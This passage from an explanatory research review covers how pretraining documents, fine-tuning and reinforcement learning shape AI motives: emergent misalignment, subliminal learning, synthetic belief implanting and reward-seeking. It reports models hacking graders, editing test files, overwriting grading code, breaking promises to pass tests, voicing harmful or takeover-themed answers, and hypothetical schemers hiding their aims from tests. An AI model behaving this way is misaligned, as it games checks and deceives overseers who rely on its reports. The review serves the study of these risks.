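All the versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning. The last column gives the results when the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with aligned examples throughout still chose far fewer misaligned answers than the baseline. Even the model with misaligned examples throughout did better than the baseline, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. That doesn't explain why this model's score had already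 fallen early in midtraining, while it was still training on misaligned documents. They trained each version only once, so chance may account for part of the result.

The two-option format makes these numbers hard to interpret. A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so 45% and 51% are close to chance, but 9% and 74% are not. A low score also may not reflect a general change of character. There were about 2,800 aligned documents for each covered question, and the held-out questions had the same format and similar topics, so a model could do well by learning to favour answers that sound cooperative. The aligned examples hardly changed the models' scores for traits such as agreeableness. Stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, affected the misalignment scores much less than documents about the tested scenarios did.

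Choosing a letter is weak evidence that a model is pursuing a goal in the behavioural sense, because the model never has to act on its choice or get round an obstacle.

### Describing a behaviour without showing it

The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* describe AI systems making particular choices, which a model could simply copy. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss reward hacking (getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend) without demonstrating it.

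Hu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents. Claude often reward hacks in one set and never does in the other. The researchers then continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, with the usual prediction loss. This method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, presents a claim as established fact in many generated articles and reports so that the model comes to believe it.

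The researchers tested the models on tasks that encouraged mild reward hacking. For example, a model asked for a positive phone review might exaggerate the phone's features and ignore its faults. In the largest model, training on documents about a reward-hacking Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. The reward-hacking documents also increased how often the model reasoned about maximising its reward in its private notes, from 0.5% of cases to 7.3%. Results for a separate model, Haiku, were similar, but two of the smaller models each failed to respond to one of the document sets.

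Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model applies something it learned from training documents to a prompt that doesn't mention it. For example, a prompt asking for a phone review doesn't mention Claude's motives, but if the model has learned that Claude maximises reward, a slightly exaggerated review becomes a better prediction of what Claude would write. The model doesn't always have to write the fact down first. Hu and colleagues found that the training documents had some effect on how often models flattered users' political views even when the models had to answer without writing notes, though not after SFT.

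The changes were small, particularly for serious misbehaviour. In one test, Haiku could cheat by overwriting the code that graded its program. It attempted this in 0.09% of cases after training on the reward-hacking documents, compared with 0.02% without them. Realistic post-training reduced these attempts to about zero and removed most of the increase in deception. Some smaller effects on reward hacking and flattery remained.

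In another experiment, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left the models with very little reward-seeking, but those that had trained on the reward-hacking documents developed substantially more during later reinforcement learning (RL). So documents can leave a tendency that ordinary tests don't detect. The experiments used at least 92 million tokens for each set of documents, far more than training data would normally contain on such a narrow topic. Some of the grading criteria were also vague enough that a harmless answer could count as reward hacking.

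### How long do the effects last?

A larger test of Tice and colleagues' documents had mostly negative results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained a reasoning model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of either the aligned or the misaligned documents. The model then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

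On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on aligned documents still did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, though the differences were smaller. In ordinary conversations, both models did as well as or better than a model trained on neither set. On tasks where the models used tools, all three had about the same average results. OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by making alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI systems in them behave. This would also fit the odd result for Tice and colleagues' misaligned-text model.

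Other kinds of document may work better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on discussions of a "Model Spec", a document that sets out how a model should behave. Two models that then received identical fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which Model Spec the earlier documents had discussed.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how robust this effect is. They invented a world where an AI dispatcher assigns voyages to trading crews. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of fairness rules that never mention price, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example decisions in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest.

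As with the agent trained in mazes where every door was red, the examples fitted two different aims. The documents determined which one the model adopted. When the charter and the price conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on charter documents, and chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time after training on documents about profit. The charter model also kept following the charter as Baines and colleagues raised the extra cost of doing so. Its persistence despite a growing incentive to change is better evidence of a goal than a single choice between two answers.

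This effect was easy to undo, however. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with decisions that favoured price over the charter, and the charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still give the rules, and it stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before.

The gradient helps explain why so few examples had such a large effect. The examples that fit both aims favour neither, while the 164 conflicting examples all favour the same aim, and nothing else in the fine-tuning data favours the other. The conflicting examples also have the same format as the test, whereas the documents only describe dispatchers' decisions.

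Training on documents worked less well for rules that no fine-tuning example demonstrated. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses 53% of the time after training on charter documents and 19% without that training. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the rates were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

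These experiments mostly use one invented setting and one run per condition. Baines and colleagues also cite more encouraging work from Anthropic, in which Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training on documents about a model's constitution improved behaviour on new tasks involving tools. The improvement could survive later RL. Documents can therefore affect what a model pursues, but the effect depends heavily on their content and on the examples that come after them.

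### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a broader change, called emergent misalignment, after ordinary SFT on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programs with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the answers didn't mention. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice, expressed a willingness to harm people or talked of taking over the world when asked questions unrelated to code.

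*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two comparisons that help identify the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So the flawed code alone wasn't enough, and it also mattered that the code would harm someone who had asked for ordinary help.

The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

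Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences that didn't hint at a harmful ending. One was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Three of the 12 models became misaligned in one of their two training runs, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did in both. Those two models each have more than 200 billion weights, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found the effect in an even larger Qwen model.

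Misalignment tended to appear after a model had learned the coding task. On average, models had made 93% of their progress on writing insecure code by the last checkpoint without statistically significant misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that overtraining causes the misalignment. But their models went through the examples only once, which isn't an unusual amount of training, and a model may already be slightly misaligned at a checkpoint where the result isn't statistically significant.

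Later training can also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. After 10,000 examples, misaligned answers to the usual questions almost disappeared, but they returned at a low rate when prompts resembled the original coding data.

### Why would a narrow habit spread?

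A possible explanation is that the examples change which character the model predicts. The model could learn to insert flaws only when it writes code, or it could shift towards a character who generally wants to harm users. Either change lowers the loss on the training examples, but the shift in character also affects answers to other questions.

A simplified model shows why the gradient can favour such a shift. Suppose the model's prediction mixes several characters, and character $k$ has share $\pi_k$:

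$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k \, p_k(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that character $k$ would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If $z_k$ is the logit that sets the character's share, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial z_k} = P(k \mid x, y) - \pi_k$$

where $P(k \mid x,y)$ is the part of the answer's total probability that comes from character $k$. Training strengthens a character if it explains the answer better than the other characters do.

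Say a careful assistant has a share of 99% and writes a hidden flaw with probability 0.05, while a malicious character has a share of 1% and does so with probability 0.5. The malicious character then accounts for 0.005 of the total probability of 0.0545, or about 9%. This is more than its 1% share, so the gradient raises the share. Now suppose the user asks for flawed code to use in a lesson, and the careful assistant would also supply it with probability 0.5. The malicious character accounts for just 1% of the total, and the gradient for its share is zero. This matches the result for educational requests. (A real network doesn't store a list of characters, and the careful assistant could also learn to write more flaws without becoming malicious.)

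Evidence from inside networks gives this account some support. Researchers look for persona features, patterns in the activations that correspond to kinds of character. Earlier work summarised in *Follow the Gradient* found that models fine-tuned on different harmful tasks converge on a shared direction in their activations. It argued that this general solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss than a task-specific one.

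Schreiber and Goldstein cite related findings. Giordani and colleagues found a very similar direction in a model before the harmful fine-tuning, which suggests the fine-tuning used something the model already had. Dunefsky and Cohan found that they could produce broad misalignment by training a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations. Other researchers realigned models by adjusting the features they had identified.

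Still, a single "malicious character" switch is probably too simple an explanation. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions research that found several persona features involved in emergent misalignment. It also mentions an attempt to prevent the misalignment by restricting selected features, which worked at first, but the misalignment returned with longer training, apparently through other parts of the network. Misalignment also appears late, whereas in the simplified model the malicious character's share grows from the first step.

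### Traits carried by unrelated data

In emergent misalignment, a reader can see that the code in the training data is bad, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can also pass between models through data with no visible connection to it. They called this subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe and repeat the basic experiment. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls, for example. The teacher then continues thousands of number sequences, and a filter removes anything except correctly formatted numbers. A "student" that starts as a copy of the same model, without the prompt, trains on 10,000 of these answers. When someone asks for its favourite animal, it says "owl" more often than a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

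Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains how this can happen. Let the teacher and student start with weights $\theta_0$, and suppose that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be a table of how much each output on the training prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

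$$\Delta_S = \eta \, J^{\top} J \, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To compare the two changes, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results:

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. If the trait affects the outputs on these prompts at all, the student moves partly towards it. The derivation doesn't depend on what the prompts are about.

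For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its liking for owls is $a$, and its output on number prompts is $0.5a + b$. Training the teacher to like owls raises its $a$ by 1, which raises its number output by 0.5. The student then trains to match that output. With a step size of 0.4, one step raises the student's $a$ by 0.1 and its $b$ by 0.2. The student now likes owls slightly more, although it trained only on numbers.

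A different student might compute its number output as $-0.5a + b$. The same data would lower that student's $a$ by 0.1, which would weaken its preference for owls. The effect depends on how each network's weights connect its number output to its preference for owls, since the numbers contain no statement about owls that both students could learn. This is why shared starting weights matter.

The effect also occurs in a small image network, without any language. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a teacher network that learns to recognise handwritten digits but also has extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student network trains only to match these extra outputs on images of random noise, with no digits or labels. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports a version of this experiment in which students recognised digits with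 55% accuracy on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

The theorem covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not move the student towards the teacher, particularly if the teacher has changed a lot. In the digit experiment, about 78% of the student's steps pointed in a direction that helped it recognise digits. The average match was only 0.0075, where 1 is a perfect match, so the effect came from many steps that each contributed very little. Liu and colleagues found something similar in language models, where the effect of any one example was hard to predict but the differences accumulated over 200 steps.

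### How general is subliminal learning?

Follow-up studies confirm that subliminal learning occurs, but much less uniformly than the theorem might suggest. Van der Weijden and colleagues found strong effects in Qwen2.5-7B. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, it named him as its favourite politician in 78% of answers, up from about 0.06%. Sequences of chess moves also transmitted preferences. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers meant to promote them, and another model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), however, found subliminal learning in all eight new kinds of training task it tested.

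Some of the variation comes from the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect when all the weights were trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the opening instructions in the prompt. One student model named wolves 50% of the time when the test used the same instructions as its training, but only 13% of the time without them, close to the 9% rate before training.

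Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning doesn't always require LoRA. When they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small base model, the preference still passed to the student. They also found some transfer between models with different starting weights, which earlier results had suggested might be impossible.

A student model can pick up its teacher's animal preference without sharing the teacher's starting weights, but the effect is much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, typically by about 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% did, typically by less than one point.

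It is still unclear what in the data carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) traced the effect to a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Masking these positions out of the loss removed most of the effect. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the signal depends on meaningful associations, such as a link between cats and the number nine. They added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared. This should weaken meaningful associations, but it made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. The result suggests that the signal depends on accidental connections in the network, as in the two-weight example.

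Tang and colleagues found a simpler signal in some models, which was how often each number occurred. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that kept each number's frequency, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia experiments, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Studies disagree about whether rewording destroys the signal. Hadley and Gultepe cite evidence that it does, whereas *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites cases in which students acquired the trait from paraphrased text and even from text that contradicted it.

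A favourite animal is also a poor test of what a model pursues. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that these experiments can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one that has only become more likely to mention the same thing. In a more relevant experiment by Liu and colleagues, a Qwen student trained on a malicious teacher's number sequences gave misaligned answers about 30% of the time. A single word becoming more likely can't explain this, though the answers don't show that the student would keep working towards a harmful outcome.

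## When does reinforcement learning produce reward-seeking?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can lead a model to choose its behaviour according to what it believes a grader rewards. The best evidence comes from one OpenAI training run, where this tendency grew during training. An attempt to find the same effect in an open model failed, and nobody has yet established which features of RL determine whether it occurs.

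### Hacking, seeking and valuing

Suppose a model is given a list of toy trains, some going east and some west, and must find a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The grader checks only that the answer gives the right direction for every train on the list. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* finds that models trained with RL on such tasks stopped looking for rules and instead listed the answer for each item, which the grader accepted.

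This is reward hacking, and the paper argues that the models didn't simply misunderstand the task. But the behaviour alone doesn't show why they did it. They may have picked up a habit that happened to score well. Or they may have worked out what the grader checks and answered accordingly, which would be reward-seeking.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that neither of these implies the other. A coding model could always add a command that skips difficult tests, without considering what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model could behave well as long as it believed that the grader rewards good behaviour. A reward-seeking model also need not value reward for its own sake. It might want high scores so that developers don't modify it.

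Alex Turner thinks almost all the reward hacking seen in language models so far consists of unintended solutions, such as writing a test's expected outputs into the code. Turner predicts that ordinary RL won't spontaneously produce a model that pursues the reward signal itself. To prove this wrong by Turner's criteria, a model would have to try to influence the signal, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward, without having been instructed to maximise reward or fine-tuned on examples of doing so. Given a clear choice between raising the signal without doing the task and finishing the task without raising the signal, it would also have to choose the signal more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.

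Even that might not show that RL was responsible, because the model could have learned from pretraining text that clever AI systems always chase reward. Turner therefore adds a stricter test. A result could pass it by reappearing in a model that had never trained on text about AI.

The evidence so far fits Turner's prediction. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, researchers tried to lead Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function, and it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. But the experiment tested only for tampering. A model could leave the reward function alone and still choose every action in order to score well, and Turner accepts that we have no reliable way to test for this.

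A model's written reasoning can't establish whether it seeks reward. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" might be talking loosely about doing well, copying a phrase from text about AI, or sincerely stating its goal. A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues avoid these problems by asking a narrower question: does a model's behaviour change when its beliefs about the grader change?

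The obvious way to test whether a model seeks reward is to tell it in a prompt what the grader wants. This sometimes works. One version of OpenAI's o3, asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, answered 4. But capable models are often suspicious of such notes. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on these experiments, one model sided with the user because it thought the graders would reward that. This was reward-seeking, but the result would have looked like the opposite.

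The researchers therefore put the beliefs into the weights, using synthetic document fine-tuning. Most of their documents were about harmless choices of coding style. For example, Python programmers can build a list in one expression, called a list comprehension, or with a loop that adds the items one at a time. Some documents said that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to comprehensions. None described an AI system acting on this information, since a model might simply have imitated it. (The documents about a reward-hacking Claude in Hu and colleagues' experiment did describe the behaviour.)

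The method failed in early trials, when each model learned about only one party's preference. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favored comprehensions. The model concluded that OpenAI's leaders must support the law and started writing comprehensions. A model that wanted to help users could make a similar inference about a grader, and would then look like a reward-seeker.

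The final version sets two parties against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents say that the grader $G$ prefers some feature $f$ and that another party $D$, such as users, prefers the alternative. A second copy trains on documents that say the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy's answers have the feature and $\neg f$ stands for the alternative. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

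An effect can look small in percentage points when a behaviour is already very common or very rare, so most of the paper's comparisons use log-odds, the natural logarithm of $R/(1-R)$. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is about as large as one from 95% to 98%.

Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens, half about each of two parties. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The researchers included the law as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code.

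### The o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) from an o3 training run that used RL to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

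On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little. They should have grown too if later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents or at following authorities in general.

The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller on ordinary agentic programming and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, where some comparisons showed no clear increase. The researchers don't know why. The models may have been less likely to reason about graders in those tasks, or they may have recalled the documents less often.

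They also tried a choice that matters more than coding style. In the promise task, a supervisor has the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needs to finish the job. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. Others learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

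| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. In its reasoning, one late copy recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then worked out that a grader running unit tests would fail an honest answer, made the promise and broke it.

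The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The other copy changed much more, becoming mostly honest once it believed that the grader wanted honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. A second test, which puts the model under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small gap between the copies early on and a large one later.

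These results come closer to meeting the behavioural definition of a goal than most of the evidence on training text. When the apparent route to reward changed, the model followed it, even where that meant ignoring its developer's wishes. The results don't meet Turner's conditions, because no copy of the model had to choose between reward and the task while able to reach the reward signal. They also can't show whether the model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. All of them come from a single training run, mostly on short and simple tasks.

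### Does the method measure what it should?

Nobody knows in advance whether o3 is a reward-seeker, so the researchers also tested the method on models whose preferences they had chosen. They fine-tuned three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each model favored the party it had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the method gave the expected result for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader.

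This may be a fault in that model rather than in the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and further training moved it only part of the way towards users. A reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* noted that gpt-oss-120b, unlike the o3 checkpoints, had been through safety training, and concluded that such training doesn't necessarily remove the lean towards the grader.

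A further test used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. The documents never mentioned the models' method of cheating, so the change can't be a narrow habit of editing test files. Redwood's researchers also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become the more strongly reward-seeking of the two.

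I think this is better evidence about reward hacking than about the method. Whether hacking makes a model more reward-seeking was an open question, so if the gap hadn't grown, either the method could have failed or the models could just have been hacking out of habit. The match with Redwood's impressions gives the method some support, but there were only two models to compare.

Højmark and colleagues collect related signs from companies' own reports. In about 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations detected evidence of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes on the activations could distinguish environments by how easy they were to hack, and this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its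 behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which shows that the model was using the representation. But using information about a grader doesn't mean that the model prefers the grader's wishes to the developer's.

### An attempt with Olmo 3

In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, done as a project for a course in AI safety research. The effect did not replicate. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. Anyone can compare Olmo before and after this stage because the Allen Institute for AI has published both sets of weights.

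Several differences between the two experiments might explain this. Højmark and colleagues compared four points along one RL run and retrained all of o3's weights on the documents. The Olmo project compared the model before and after RL and trained adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. Adapters can't be the whole explanation, because Højmark and colleagues used them successfully with gpt-oss-120b. Olmo had also been through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning before RL began, and its RL stage, with about 100,000 prompts, was probably far smaller than OpenAI's.

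The method could also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable. They warn that if someone finds no effect in a new model, it may be unclear whether this is because the model isn't a reward-seeker or because the documents didn't work.

Other evidence suggests that the amount of RL could matter. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often Olmo writes in its reasoning that it is being tested. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with preference tuning and rose again with RL. It roughly doubled between two releases of the 32-billion-weight model that differed only in about three more weeks of RL. Noticing a test is related to trying to satisfy its grader, though not the same, and it would be natural to repeat the reward-seeking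 experiment on the later release.

The evidence so far is one production run where reward-seeking grew and one smaller open run where it apparently didn't. I put more weight on the o3 result because it comes with controls and a larger set of tests, but it doesn't establish a general law about RL.

### Behavioural selection

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) treat reward-seeking in RL as one outcome of a more general process. A computation inside a network gains influence if it leads to actions that training reinforces. So we should expect trained models to contain computations that help cause their own selection.

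The formula given earlier for a network that sometimes aims at reward works for any other trait too. How fast the trait spreads depends only on how common it is and how much better the attempts that show it score. A habit, a wish to help and a wish for reward all spread equally fast if they are equally common and score equally well. (In a real network, training on one task also changes behaviour on others.)

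Mallen and Shlegeris use a causal diagram to work out which motivations would score best. They imagine a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Wanting to pass the correct tests isn't enough to get the highest reward, because some tests are wrong and the reward model's score depends on other things. If the agent instead wants a high number in the training log, and can edit the log without affecting the reward that RL uses, it will do so and gain no influence. But if its best option is to pass the tests, it will do as well as an agent that wants the reward itself. How well a motivation does in training can therefore depend on what the agent is able to do.

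They describe three kinds of motivation that could all score perfectly in this example. Fitness-seekers, which include reward-seekers, want to be selected or want something that leads directly to being selected. Schemers want a later result, such as long-term power, and need to survive training to get it. The third kind is a kludge of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and flattering the user in conversation, which together cover everything that training rewards.

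These agents could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. Some of them might be told apart by what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the tendency away. An agent that wanted influence after release would refuse, to hide its aims. Such tests select against plain reward-seekers, but they could favour schemers if developers can't detect them.

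The model alone doesn't determine which of these to expect, since that also depends on what a network tends to learn. Pretraining still strongly influences current AI models, and many probably finish RL without using hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. A single general motive might take fewer weights to represent than a large collection of special ones, but a habit is quicker to carry out than reasoning about how to be selected. Mallen and Shlegeris also admit that the order of events might matter too much for their approach to work. For example, a network that is penalized for a crude hack early on may never discover a subtler version that would have succeeded.

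### Does variety favour reward-seeking?

A collection of habits works only if the model has a suitable one for each task. On a new kind of task, reasoning about the grader works better than relying on habits if the model can guess what the grader will reward. This idea underlies *Physics of RL*, the mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

On a single task in that model, reward-seeking can win by scoring better from the start, provided the habit doesn't catch up too quickly, or by starting level and improving faster. With many tasks, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more task variety it needs to become dominant. This relationship is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, and it remained so in simulations where the tasks varied in difficulty and in how much they resembled each other. A very low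 starting rate would therefore offer only limited protection, because enough variety could overcome it.

The essay's argument depends heavily on its assumptions. A commenter objected that reward-seeking might only help a model that already has ordinary skill. A model has to know how to program before thinking about the grader helps it pass a test, and if learning to think about graders takes extra training, that training might be more useful for improving its programming. Harmless abilities such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks, so variety in the tasks should favour them for the same reasons it would favour reward-seeking.

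Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, is an attempt to make such arguments more rigorous. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research helped write the framework and tested it on a range of RL set-ups and models. They hope that developers who know which pressure spreads a bad trait can remove that pressure, instead of training against the behaviour after it appears.

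### When hacking spreads

Learning to hack rewards can also affect a model's behaviour in situations that have nothing to do with a grader. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models that learned to hack in production RL became more broadly misaligned, much as Betley and colleagues had found with models trained on insecure code. The effect can be uneven, though. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model from Anthropic's research that cared about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation.

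*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* partly reproduced the result outside Anthropic with open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. It compared models that had learned about hacking from synthetic documents with models told about it in their prompts. The prompted models gave the most extreme answers, but some of the document-trained models gave misaligned answers more often. Runs without a certain training penalty also showed more misalignment, and in those runs the model reasoned about the hack before using it.

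Other models have learned to hack without this happening. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026) describes one such case. One possible explanation is that the effect depends on whether the model associates the hack with cheating. If documents have presented a trick as cheating, RL that reinforces the trick may also strengthen the kind of character who cheats. A model that finds the same trick by trial and error might learn only that it works. This would fit the earlier finding that training on insecure code did not cause broader misalignment when the user had asked for such code. It would also fit the greater misalignment in models that reasoned about the hack, and would help explain why telling a model that hacking is allowed can reduce broader misalignment. But these studies differ in too many ways to establish this explanation.

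Wider misalignment and reward-seeking are separate problems. A model that expresses a wish to harm people wouldn't score well with any sensible grader, and the late o3 checkpoint became more honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

### What carries over to prediction training

The selection argument also applies to prediction training, but with a different result. Gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss, and varied text favours general methods over memorised ones, as Mallen and Shlegeris point out. But thinking about the loss hardly ever improves a prediction, so training does little to strengthen such thinking.

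Prediction training supplies much of what reward-seeking requires. Models learn from text what graders are. The o3 experiment relied on this, as all the beliefs about graders that it used came from training on documents with an ordinary next-token loss. Supervised examples can also teach the behaviour directly. To make their grader-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b, Højmark and colleagues had the model act on the grader's behalf, kept the attempts that matched the grader's preferences, and rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the grader looked like the model's own aim. They then fine-tuned the model on the results. It learned to side with the grader without ever receiving a reward, so a developer who trains a new model on text from a reward-seeking one could pass on the tendency.

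Supervised training doesn't give a model the freedom that RL does in how it reaches an answer. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studies the strange and sometimes apparently meaningless language that appears in models' written reasoning after RL. Koller proves that RL with verifiable rewards allows this language to drift without limit, whereas supervised fine-tuning doesn't, and that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. In the paper's experiments, the drift appeared when models had to learn reasoning that the base model couldn't already produce.

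Koller's results are about language, but the same freedom matters for a model's motives. In supervised training, each reasoning token that counts toward the loss has a target, so the model learns to reason about graders only if the examples contain such reasoning. When a grader scores just the final answer, the model can reason in any way that leads to a high score, including by considering what the grader will reward.

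## How should data and objectives be chosen?

Training strengthens whatever makes the favoured outputs more likely, so developers can't give a model an aim just by choosing a loss or a reward. They also have to consider what each update will strengthen. For example, a developer might have thousands of coding problems with solutions, many of which cheat by returning the answer to the one test shown in the problem. Training on these solutions might teach the model a coding trick, or it might make the model more likely to cheat in general. The developer could delete the bad solutions, keep them without training the model to write them, add an instruction that asks for cheating, or have the model write its own solutions and score those.

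### Adding good text and removing bad text

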